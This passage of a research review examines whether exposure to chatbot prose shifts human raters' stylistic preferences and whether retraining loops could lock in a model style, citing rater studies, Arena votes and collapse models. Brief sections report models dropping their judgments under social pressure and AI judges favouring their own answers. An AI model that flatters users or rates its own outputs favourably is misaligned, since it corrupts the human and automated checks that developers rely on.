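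Graphite's data suggest that such turnover is general. Druck looked for "tells", words and patterns that a model uses much more often than people do. GPT-6 Astra used the best-known ones, such as "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than human writers. Astra still had about 3,700 other tells, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two models shared only 45% of the tells found in either. GPT-5.6 Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's overall word choice was further from human writing than that of the much older GPT-4.1.

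Claude models have moved the other way. Claude Opus 5's overall word choice was closer to human writing than Claude Opus 4's. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Graphite's measure of the distance from human word use fell further, from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. The newer model still had 2,548 tells. Developers can evidently bring a model's vocabulary closer to people's, but removing its famous habits doesn't guarantee that.

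Using fewer em dashes doesn't guarantee that readers will find a model's writing more natural. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave 900 questions to Claude Fable 5.2 and its predecessor, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味* (2026). The new model used about one em dash in every 20 answers, down from 6.4 per answer. But it had an estimated 25% chance of beating its predecessor when the two were compared for naturalness.

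On this evidence, stigma mostly replaces one set of markers with another. People can avoid only the habits they recognise, and a new model can introduce thousands before readers have identified a dozen. Stigma also doesn't return human language to its earlier state. "Delve" now seems to be rarer in speech than it would have been without ChatGPT, and some writers have given up the em dash, which they used long before chatbots did.

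## Whether exposure to model prose changes what raters prefer

The exposed-rater hypothesis holds that raters read a lot of model prose, come to find it normal or good, choose it more often when they compare answers, and so train the next model towards it. A rater who has stopped saying "delve" may still choose the more chatbot-like of two answers.

The first and last steps are easy to accept. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults in recent surveys use AI daily. In the last step, a reward model learns whatever its raters choose and can exaggerate it. The steps between are more doubtful, because people can get used to a style without liking it, or like it without choosing it over a more accurate answer.

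### Why exposure could work in either direction

The mere-exposure effect is people's tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly. This may happen partly because familiar wording is easier to read, and readers can mistake that ease for quality.

Repetition can also bore people, and they can reject an answer for using a familiar phrase that has become stigmatized. Exposure may change their standards too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) draws on adaptation-level theory, which says that people judge a thing against a reference point formed by all the similar things they have experienced. By this theory, someone who has read a hundred polished answers would come to expect polish and stop giving credit for it.

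Raters in preference training usually compare two model answers, which makes the hypothesis harder to test. If exposure makes a rater like both answers more by the same amount, the choice stays the same. Exposure matters for style only if it changes how raters choose between an answer that is more typical of model prose and one that is less typical. Evidence that people come to like chatbots more in general therefore doesn't show that exposure changes which style raters prefer.

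### Who prefers model prose now

Readers already differ a great deal in how they judge model prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), trained writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Two groups, 28 people from graduate programmes in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers, then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

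When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, trained readers chose the AI passage for writing quality about 27% of the time, and general readers chose it about 57% of the time. These percentages are converted from the published odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82. The ratios look more extreme because they divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which in effect counts each choice twice.

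The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors. After that, both groups preferred the AI passages for quality, the trained readers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. The extra training also removed most signs of AI. Pangram's detector flagged 97% of the earlier AI passages but only 3% of the new ones. Among the earlier passages, the trained readers liked a text less the more AI-like the detector rated it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. The general readers didn't like such texts any less. So the trained readers seem to have objected to the usual model style, since they preferred AI passages that lacked it.

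People often rate model prose more favourably when its purpose is to inform. In Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, 99 Americans compared fact-checking articles of similar length by professionals and LLMs, again without knowing that AI was involved. About 62% of participants favoured the LLM articles for clarity, completeness and persuasiveness, and many mentioned their structure and neutral tone. However, in the full collection these articles came from, the LLM articles used less evidence than the human ones.

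Miletić and Falk had 20 language technology researchers each compare 20 scientific passages with versions that GPT-3.5 had improved. On a scale from -2 to 2, where 0 means no preference, the ratings favoured the GPT-3.5 versions by 0.44 for clarity, 0.25 for excitement and 0.12 for authenticity. The difference for trustworthiness, 0.08, could be due to chance. Miletić and Falk picked the pairs from among those that differed most, so an average edit would probably matter less.

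Five participants gave interviews afterwards, and most of what they said about LLM writing was negative, but the whole group's ratings were positive overall. Five interviews are only weak evidence, but they suggest that people may reward a style in a blind comparison that they would criticise if asked about it, and that stigma may protect preference data less than complaints about AI writing imply.

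Ordinary readers don't always prefer model prose either. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), participants chose between a human and an LLM reply at each of 23 turns. At 20 of those turns, fewer than half chose the LLM reply. The share choosing the LLM fell slightly over the dialogue, but the decline could easily be due to chance.

### Why differences between readers don't show an effect of exposure

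The fiction study does not show that general readers came to like AI fiction through exposure to chatbots. Its two groups of readers differ in literary training, and probably in what they read and how they earn a living. The trained readers also wrote the human passages, though none of them judged their own. They may use chatbots as much as anyone else.

Expertise can explain much of the pattern by itself. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five datasets in which 101 people had judged 1,471 human and AI stories. They measured 17 features of each story and built a separate statistical model of each reader's choices. The readers fell into two groups. The first, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary. The second, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and changes in emotion. A language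 model that writes clear, smooth stories would please the first group more than the second even if nobody's taste had changed.

Differences between heavy and light chatbot users may not come from exposure, since people who already like model prose have more reason to use a chatbot. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) found that people who used AI writing tools every day felt more comfortable reading generated text than less frequent users did. Frequent users also trusted the tools more, although frequency of use explained less than 1% of the variation in trust. The researchers made the comfort comparison after seeing their data, and it doesn't show whether using the tools made people more comfortable or more comfortable people used them more.

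### Experiments that come close

A direct test would randomly assign some people to read more model prose than others and later ask them to choose between styles. No such test has been found, although several experiments include part of one. In the picture game described earlier, participants later preferred the chatbot's word 63% of the time, but a choice between "cup" and "mug" is weak evidence of how someone would judge a whole answer.

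The earliest of these experiments, in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), found no shift. Its main aim was to learn people's preferences efficiently. GPT-4 questioned some of the 388 participants for up to five minutes. The topics were which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Others wrote down their preferences without talking to a model. Everyone then answered the same test questions, and the two groups' answers roughly matched.

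This result is reassuring about one short conversation, but it's weak evidence about style. Each combination of method and topic had only 20 to 30 participants, so a modest shift could have gone undetected. None of the questions was about prose, and five minutes is very little exposure compared with months of daily use.

Other studies found changes, but in what people thought of the tools. In *Tailored to you*, participants found a chatbot more competent and useful with each session, whichever version they used. This might be because they became familiar with the chatbot, or because they got better at getting good answers from it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found in experiments that an emotional conversation changed whether people wanted an AI or a human partner next. The paper notes that participants chose immediately afterwards, so the effect may have been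 brief.

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) is more directly about style. After editing AI drafts to sound like themselves, 81 participants said they were more likely than before to use AI where personal style matters. But only three wanted to use the drafts unedited, while 58 would edit them and 20 would write without AI.

### Ratings followed over time

If exposure changes taste, ratings collected over years should show it. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) returned in September 2025 to 530 people who had rated model answers in late 2023. The share who used LLMs daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and 76% of the group used them more often than before.

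Participants' stated preferences hardly changed. In 2023, they each wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. When they reread those sentences, 92% agreed that they still reflected their preferences, and just under half made changes, usually small ones. However, this comparison may miss changes in taste, since someone can keep asking for honest, concise answers while growing fonder of a particular rhythm or layout. People may also be inclined to agree with their own earlier words.

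Kirk and colleagues trained a Llama model on the group's 2023 ratings. In 2025, participants compared first answers from four versions of the model blind. They chose the version trained on everyone's pooled ratings 28.5% of the time and the ordinary Llama version 22.0% of the time, so the 2023 ratings still partly predicted preferences in 2025. A good part of the advantage came from length, because the retrained model wrote longer answers and each additional 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds of being chosen.

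That doesn't show whether the taste for length grew, because participants judged different answers in the two years, and in 2023 the researchers told the models to stay under 50 words. But the released data link each person's choices to their reported LLM use in both years, so researchers could at least check whether people whose use grew chose differently from the rest.

Chen and colleagues had far more data. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". To hold the models fixed, the researchers kept only votes on pairs of models whose versions didn't change, which left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Of these, 17.1% were "both are bad". The table shows how quickly that share rose in each comparison.

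| Comparison | Change per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models, all votes | +1.71 |
| Same pair of models, 2024 only | +1.91 |
| Same voter over time | +1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart | +2.30 |
| First recorded vote, by month of arrival | +1.25 |

The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, so practice on the site can't be the only cause. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts hardly changed the trend, though these controls might miss subtler changes in the prompts. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that prompts tend to become more specific over time, and a specific request is easier to get wrong.

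These results count against the simplest form of the hypothesis, that familiarity with model prose makes people easier to please. Voters became harder to please over months when most of them were presumably reading more of it. Within the same calendar month, voters with at least ten earlier votes also rejected both answers 2.56 points more often than other voters, though people who keep returning to such a site may have been stricter from the start.

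The votes are much weaker evidence about style. The data don't include the models' answers, so the researchers couldn't test whether voters had come to favour lists, em dashes or a certain tone. The stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat in 2024, but the stronger model doesn't always have the more typical style. If voters moved towards that style, the stronger model would gain votes in some pairs and lose them in others, and the combined share could stay the same.

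Chen and colleagues didn't measure how much AI each voter used elsewhere. They identified voters by network address, so several people may count as one. The average quality of models on the site also rose at an almost constant rate, so it's impossible to separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

### How stable ratings are

A small change in taste is hard to detect if people's ratings vary anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in two public datasets, one of which was the 2023 ratings that Kirk and colleagues later built on. In those ratings, they found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 19.9% of these cases. In the other dataset, where people rated how harmful a request was, the figure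 was 35.7%, but the paired requests were less alike.

One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues think many such scores don't reflect a preference, because the text gives the rater no reason to have one. They expect clear differences in quality to produce steadier judgments. Most choices between two fluent, correct answers with different styles probably fall between these cases. The 2023 raters also used a slider that hid the number, so some of the variation is imprecision. In the 2025 study, participants both scored and ranked the same four conversations, and their top-scored conversation was also their top-ranked one 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

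*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly people hold such preferences. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. On four trials per participant, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants didn't report the switch in 91% of these 200 trials, and many justified the answer they had rejected. One participant had chosen an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the switch, the participant praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

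The result suggests that many people weren't strongly attached to the answer they picked. It doesn't show that their original choices were wrong or random, because the switch came after the choice. The page also showed only one answer, so people couldn't compare the two. Wu cites earlier research in which people were shown a face they hadn't chosen as if it were their choice, and later tended to prefer it. If weak preferences can change that easily, months of reading model prose might change them too, although the experiment didn't test this.

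Raters' preferences also depend on how the question is worded. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), users favoured a model's original answers when asked only for their immediate preference. When they were also asked to consider self-discovery, they chose a retrained model's answers more often, though not clearly more than half the time.

People also change their minds about an answer after using it. The eight participants in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) rated chatbot answers again about two days later, and their trust ratings changed most clearly. Some had tried a recipe or run code from the answers in the meantime. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tracked people's moral choices over repeated sessions. For some participants, AI models trained on earlier choices predicted later ones less and less accurately, as would happen if their preferences had really changed.

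### Random error and a shared shift

Random inconsistency does not favour any style. If raters prefer one style 60% of the time but answer 30% of the questions at random, the recorded share falls to 57%, closer to an even split. More ratings help because the random errors cancel out.

A shift that many raters share doesn't cancel out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this point about a different kind of exposure. They propose that raters under stress, or who see a lot of distressing material, may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. The paper makes five predictions, including that this preference grows with the amount of such material a rater has seen, but it has no data to test them. Its simple model of averaging applies equally well to exposure to prose:

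recorded share = p + f · d

Here p is the share of choices an answer would receive without the shift, f is the fraction of ratings that come from affected people, and d is the increase in how often those people choose the answer. If 60% of the ratings come from exposed raters and exposure raises their choice of the model-typical answer from 50% to 55%, the recorded share is 53%. A million more ratings from the same population would only make the 53% estimate more precise. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 53% share corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12, slightly more than the gap implied by the 52.4% preference for favoured words that Juzek and Ward reported.

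Random errors in preference data may do some harm to style. Wu trained reward models on public preference data after reversing some of the choices. With 10% reversed, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer might not notice. With half reversed, which leaves no information about preferences, the model's scores followed answer length much more closely. A reward model that learns little from its raters may score answers by surface features such as length, even if no rater has come to like those features.

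### When a model does the rating

Recorded preferences can change without any change in human taste if raters let a model choose for them. A rater who is paid by the task could paste both answers into a chatbot, ask which is better, and submit the chatbot's choice as a human preference. The company that buys the ratings might not be able to detect this from the data alone, and would believe it had an independent human check.

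Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and the same four conversations, and asked it to rank the conversations as that person would. It picked the person's actual favourite 40.1% of the time. Across the whole group, it ranked the four versions almost correctly, but swapped the top two. If raters relied on one chatbot, their average rankings could therefore look normal while individual tastes disappeared. The simulated raters also shared people's preference for longer answers, so they wouldn't correct that bias.

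Even a conscientious rater who consults a chatbot may not get an independent opinion. When Wu put explicit social pressure on models to abandon a choice, the typical model did so in 91.4% of trials. A rater who hints at a favourite and asks the chatbot to confirm it will probably get agreement.

Developers also use AI judges openly, and several studies have found that these judges favour their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured how far a judge overrated its own answers compared with a more reliable reference verdict. For Llama 3.1 8B, this excess was 18.7%, and it fell to 7.2% after the researchers rewrote the answers in another style. For the larger Qwen2.5 72B Instruct, it fell from 2.0% to 1.2%. Style therefore accounts for part of the favouritism, and content may account for the rest.

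Measuring this bias is difficult, because a good model may prefer its own answer simply because the answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeats earlier tests with this problem in mind. One of these is a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. The 2026 paper relies mainly on GPT-5 to decide which summaries are better. This makes large tests affordable, but if GPT-5 shares the preference being tested, its judgments contain the same bias.

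A judge that favours its own answers may not favour model prose in general. The closest evidence for a general taste comes from Peng and colleagues, who found that judges from two companies liked unneeded "not X, but Y" constructions. The finding covers one construction in one language, but replacing one judge with the other would not have removed the preference.

### A study that would settle the question

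Chen and colleagues propose most of what a better test would need. They suggest asking the same people to rate fixed answers at intervals, and running an experiment that exposes people to stronger or weaker AI before they rate the same saved pairs of answers. To test style, the answers in each pair would need to have the same content and accuracy and differ only in how they are written. Some pairs could compare human prose from before 2022 with a model's rewrite of it, and others could compare the habits of different model generations. If exposure matters, people should come to prefer the style they have been reading, and a preference for early ChatGPT's vocabulary should fade as newer models replace it.

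The panel would rate the pairs once a year. A new group would rate them each time as well, to show how much of any change comes from having seen the questions before. Each participant would choose the better answer in a pair and say separately whether each answer was acceptable. This would distinguish a change in taste from the rising standard on Chatbot Arena. The researchers would need to keep the answers private so that developers couldn't train on them.

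How often someone uses AI is a poor measure of their exposure to model prose. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who reported frequent LLM use were no better than others at recognising AI text, unlike the frequent users whom Russell and colleagues studied. People may use a chatbot to write code and read little of its prose, or read AI-edited text all day without ever opening a chatbot. With participants' consent, software could record how much model text they read and which models produced it.

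People choose their own exposure, and even good records wouldn't solve that problem. A second part of the study would therefore randomly assign people to one of two equally capable assistants with different styles for about two months. They would rate the fixed pairs before, immediately after and a month later. Simulated raters couldn't replace them, because models can respond differently to repetition. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), repetition made one model rate statements higher in every respect, while another rated them slightly truer but lower in other respects.

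The study would need about 4,400 independent ratings in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 53%. If each person gives 20 ratings and each person's ratings correlate at 0.05, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, to about 8,500 ratings from 425 people per group. Each group would then have roughly twice as many ratings as Juzek and Ward kept in their whole experiment.

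The hypothesis would gain support if each group came to prefer its own assistant's style and still preferred it a month later. If both groups only became stricter about every answer, exposure would not make the next model's style more like the last one's.

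## When a model and its users could lock in a style

Even if raters come to prefer the style they read most, lock-in would take many rounds of training on their choices. No experiment has followed people and language models for that long, so the best evidence comes from mathematical models, the simplest of which don't include people.

### Retraining on a model's own text

Model collapse is the deterioration that can happen when developers train each new model on text from the previous one. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish two stages. The model first loses rare cases, and later its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

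*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the cause with a die. Roll a fair die ten times, then reweight it to match the results. If no roll came up 2, the new die can never produce a 2, and neither can any later die based on it. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the chance of such a loss in one round:

P(form is absent) = (1 - p)^M

Here p is the form's share of the text and M is the number of words in the new batch. For a given face of the die, p is 1/6 and M is 10 rolls, so the chance that the face never comes up is 16%. A word that occurs once per million words has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of a million words, but almost no chance of being absent from a hundred million.

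Riis also shows that a word's expected share stays the same from one round to the next. Chance can remove rare forms, but it doesn't favour forms typical of the model, so it can't explain why em dashes would become more common. It can still make prose blander. When Riis repeatedly retrained a simple statistical model on its own imitations of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, rare word sequences disappeared. The model then had to predict each word from a shorter context, and its continuations became more generic.

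Shumailov and colleagues ran the process on a small language model, OPT-125m. They trained it on encyclopedia text, then trained each later version on the output of the one before. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued with more text about churches, while generation 9 produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

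*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. It argues that the most alarming results depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers discard all earlier data after each round. In reality, old text, new human text and model text accumulate, and other researchers have shown that a model's average error then stays within limits. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that collapse is unavoidable with purely synthetic data, and estimates how much synthetic data developers can mix with real data without causing collapse.

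In the die example, the number of rounds until only one face remains grows in proportion to the number of rolls in each round. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, with as much text as the web holds, developers could train trillions of models before noticing such a collapse. But they do expect models to lose some rare forms, and that loss is what matters for style, because regional words and unusual constructions are rare in training text.

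### Retraining on the outputs people choose

People publish only some of what a model gives them. The image generator Midjourney produces four pictures for each request, users enlarge the one they like, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when developers retrain a model on such choices while people's tastes stay fixed.

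If users choose from a very large number of candidates, each round multiplies an output's share by exp(r), where r is the reward users attach to it, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. After t rounds the factor is exp(t·r), the same as in preference training with a penalty of 1/t for moving away from the starting model. People who pick what to publish are therefore in effect training the next model on their tastes. Ten rounds of selection would change the model as much as preference training with a penalty of 0.1. The change is slower with fewer candidates. If users choose between two at a time, no output can more than double its share in one round.

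Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward keeps rising until the model produces only the outputs that users like best. Variety among equally liked outputs survives, whereas in model collapse chance can remove anything rare. Selection alone would remove only the differences in writing that affect people's choices.

A feature can also spread without people deliberately choosing it. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image model on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. When they selected for airplanes, airplanes came to dominate the model's output. They then selected pictures that a classifier could label with confidence, whatever the class. The mix of classes still became more and more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A writing style could spread in the same way if raters rewarded clarity and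 the clearest answers happened to contain more lists.

Real data prevented this. When only a third of the training data was synthetic, the classes stayed roughly equal. The model still improved by the users' standard, as its average reward rose before levelling off.

### When tastes follow the model

In the model by Wei and colleagues, tastes also change. One rule describes how retraining changes the model:

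p_{t+1}(x) = (1 - η) · p_ref(x) + η · p_t(x) · H_t(x)

Here p_t(x) is the share of output x in what the model produces in round t, and p_ref(x) is its share in the reference data. The fraction of training data that users selected from the model's outputs is η, so 1 - η is the fraction of reference data. H_t(x) is the factor by which users' choices raise or lower the output's share. With many candidates per choice, it is:

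H_t(x) = exp(τ · r_t(x)) / (average of exp(τ · r_t) over the model's outputs)

The number τ measures how sharply users favour what they like, and at τ = 0 they choose at random. The reward r_t(x) measures how well an output matches current tastes:

r_t(x) = w_t · φ(x)

φ(x) is a list of numbers that describes the output's features, and w_t is a list of the same length that describes how much users like each feature. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Tastes then change by the other rule:

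w_{t+1} = (1 - β) · w_t + β · m_{t+1}

m_{t+1} is the average of φ(x) over the new model's outputs. β is the speed at which tastes move towards that average, from 0 (never) to 1 (completely in one round). It has nothing to do with the training penalty that an earlier formula also called β.

### A two-style example

Suppose a model-typical style has features (1, 0) and a plain style has features (0, 1), so the reward for each style is its own entry in w. Suppose also that there is no reference data, users see many candidates per choice, τ is 2 and β is 0.5. Tastes start evenly split, at (0.5, 0.5), and the model-typical style starts with a 60% share.

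In the first round, users like both styles equally, so the share stays at 60%. But they have now seen more of the model-typical style, and their tastes move to (0.55, 0.45). In the next round, their choices multiply the odds of that style by exp(2 × 0.10), or 1.22. The odds rise from 1.5 to 1.83, which is a share of 65%. From the start, the shares are:

0.60, 0.60, 0.65, 0.73, 0.84

Two rounds later the share is 98%. Nobody preferred the style at first, and it won only because it was more common. If tastes had stayed evenly split, its share would have remained at 60%. If they had started at (0.4, 0.6), the plain style would have won.

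Now suppose that 90% of the training data in each round is reference data, and that the model-typical style makes up 20% of that reference data. The style's share falls from 60% to 24% in one round and settles near 19%. The table shows results under the same rules for other amounts of reference data and for a second starting point, where the style already dominates both the model and people's tastes.

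| Reference data | Final share, starting at 60% with tastes evenly split | Final share, starting at 90% with tastes at (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 5% | 76% |
| 25% | 6% | 6% |
| 50% | 11% | 11% |
| 90% | 19% | 19% |

The starting point still decides the outcome with 20% reference data, but not above about 22%. However, a moderate amount of reference data doesn't preserve its own mix of styles. Users get used to the plain style, which makes up 80% of that data, and their choices push the other style well below its 20% share, leaving the plain style dominant.

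### What the theorems cover

Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, any output with a large enough lead will displace the others. With two styles, the theorem requires a starting share above 87.5% and tastes that already strongly favor the same style. The example locked in from a 60% share, so lock-in can happen well outside the range the theorem covers.

They also prove that the starting point stops mattering if there is enough reference data. The condition is:

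η · (L_p + 2L_w) < 1

where L_p = 2e^(2τ) · (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τ · e^(4τ). L_p limits how much a small change in the current model can alter the next one, and L_w does the same for a small change in tastes. At τ = 2, L_p + 2L_w is about 30,000, so the theorem allows only about one part in 30,000 of synthetic data. The example was stable with 10%. Even if users chose almost at random, the condition would allow at most a sixth, although any steady amount of reference data would then be enough.

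There is the same gap between the theorem and the experiments. Wei and colleagues also used CIFAR-10. In each of 20 rounds, the model generated 10,000 pictures, simulated users selected 5,000, and the researchers trained the model further on the selected pictures, mixed with varying amounts of reference data. Without reference data, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% when the users initially liked only airplanes, and cats came to dominate when the users initially liked only cats. With 90% reference data, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

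These runs used τ = 5, where the theorem allows about one part in ten billion of synthetic data. The stable runs used one part in ten, so the theorem doesn't explain why they were stable, though they do support the idea that reference data prevents lock-in. Wei and colleagues say that their limits describe the worst case and that developers can use more synthetic data in practice.

The runs also show little about drifting tastes. With β at 0.01, tastes hardly moved, and the users' strong initial preference for airplanes was enough for airplanes to take over. When Wei and colleagues raised β to 0.3, this happened more slowly because tastes first drifted towards the model's even mix.

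The simulated users were also very decisive. At τ = 5, a user devoted to airplanes picks an airplane over another picture about 99% of the time. At τ = 1, the classes stayed fairly balanced for all 20 rounds, even without reference data. Real preferences about style seem much weaker. If people completely devoted to a style chose it only 52.4% of the time, about the rate in Juzek and Ward's experiment, τ would be roughly 0.1. The model-typical style in the example would then take 42 rounds instead of five to pass 90%, and less than 2% reference data would prevent lock-in. The effective τ in real training may be higher, because reward models can amplify raters' preferences.

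### Choosing the reference data

Reference data shapes the end state, so a developer could use it to protect particular styles. Wei and colleagues describe a writing platform where poetic and technical writing would disappear because users mostly prefer casual text. The developer could require at least 8% poetic and 5% technical text, then look for the cheapest reference data that meets those minimums.

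The method is designed for the worst case, in which users select none of the protected text and the reference data must supply the whole minimum. If a third of the training data is reference data and the target is 8%, about 24% of the reference data must be in the protected style, because a third of 24% is 8%. For clearly separate styles, this minimum follows directly from the first rule. It holds in every round and for any τ if the model reproduces its training mix exactly. A program then tries different values of η and chooses the cheapest.

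The researchers tested the method on pictures, with a minimum of 8% each for frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The costs are in arbitrary units, and frogs have the highest.

| Reference data | Part of training data | Cost per round | Rarest protected class after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of classes | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Even mix of classes | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Chosen by the method | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

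The method met the target for a third less than the even mix that also met it. But its reference data was almost all from the four protected classes, with a few cars and no birds, cats, deer or dogs. A developer who protected writing styles this way would save only the styles someone had listed.

The method worked less well on text. Wei and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on news in four categories and set a minimum of 15% for world news. The method reached 14%, compared with 12% for an even mix, and cost a third more. It fell short even though the researchers had raised the target in their calculation to allow for GPT-2 not reproducing its training mix accurately. The categories were topics, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method could preserve a writing style.

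A developer would also have to decide when in training to add the reference data. Llama Instruct and Llama Base share the same pretraining text, but Instruct overuses hundreds of words that Base does not. Older human text in pretraining evidently doesn't prevent post-training from adding a style. To protect style, the reference data would probably have to include example answers and ratings from people whose tastes the models had not influenced.

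### When human text itself has changed

So far the reference data has stayed the same in every round. Human text from before late 2022 is close to a fixed reference of this kind, and Shumailov and colleagues think it gives developers who collected it early an advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the leading developers already have such text, so they don't need to set anything aside. But an old collection contains nothing about recent events, and a model that learned its style only from it would also miss ordinary changes in the language.

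Models have more influence on newer text, even when people write it. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that the exchange between people and model text can continue without any retraining, and that whatever survives this exchange becomes future training data. A developer who filtered out every AI-written page would still collect writing by people who had picked up the models' style.

Reference data keeps a model close to whatever that data contains. In the two-style example with 90% reference data, if the model-typical style made up 60% of the reference data instead of 20%, the model would settle near 61% model-typical style instead of 19%.

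If the reference data changes along with people's tastes, it eventually stops keeping the model's style stable. Suppose developers collect new human text in every round, and its mix of styles always matches current tastes. Starting from the same 60%, the model-typical style then takes over even with 90% human text, although this takes about a hundred rounds. Fresh human writing would greatly slow the loop, which may be enough in practice if developers change their methods every year or two. Preventing lock-in altogether would require some text or ratings that are independent of the models, which human authorship alone doesn't ensure.

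### A model of false beliefs

Qiu and colleagues approach lock-in from the side of belief. In their formal model, an LLM and N - 1 people estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements and also consults the LLM, which combines everyone's current beliefs. The LLM gives each person's belief a weight of λ1, and each person gives the LLM's belief a weight of λ2, where 1 would mean trusting it as much as one's own. The outcome changes at a threshold:

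(N - 1) · λ1 · λ2 = 1

The product on the left side measures how strongly a belief returns to the LLM after passing through the users once. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, it is 0.25, so old evidence comes back at a quarter of its strength and soon fades. With both weights at 0.2, it is 4, so the group counts its early errors four times, then 16 times, and becomes very confident in them. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs approach the true value when the product is at or below 1, and never do when it is above 1. In all 15 of their simulations at 1.1, the group settled on a wrong number.

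With a billion users, even tiny weights would exceed the threshold, but Qiu and colleagues note that people give each voice less weight as a group grows. We therefore can't tell from the number of users alone whether a real chatbot is above the threshold.

They also simulated discussion in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with views on a topic from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority, also played by GPT-4.1 Nano, that could see everyone's views. On all four topics, opinion converged near one end of the scale. However, the simulated people received no new evidence, and they all ran on the same model. A tendency of that model to agree, or a bias on the topic, could have produced some of the convergence.

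The double counting could affect style too, but the threshold doesn't apply, because it marks the point at which a group stops finding the truth, and styles aren't true or false. People can check a belief against the world, but the nearest test for a style is whether readers understand and like it, and what they like may have changed. Trust also matters less for style, since people in the picture game picked up a chatbot's words without noticing and so hardly needed to see it as an authority.

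### Mixed results from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for early signs of lock-in in 837,989 WildChat conversations spanning about a year. They extracted the ideas from users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with general ideas at the top and specific ones at the bottom. Two ideas count as similar if they share a small branch and as unrelated if they meet only near the top. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of ideas most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

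Among these value-laden ideas, diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Across all ideas, diversity fell for both models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but they don't think this shift explains the difference on value-laden subjects.

The researchers also tested whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, it did at all three switches they could study. They then followed the most active 1% of users to rule out a change in who was using the site. For these users, all six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant, and the one for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

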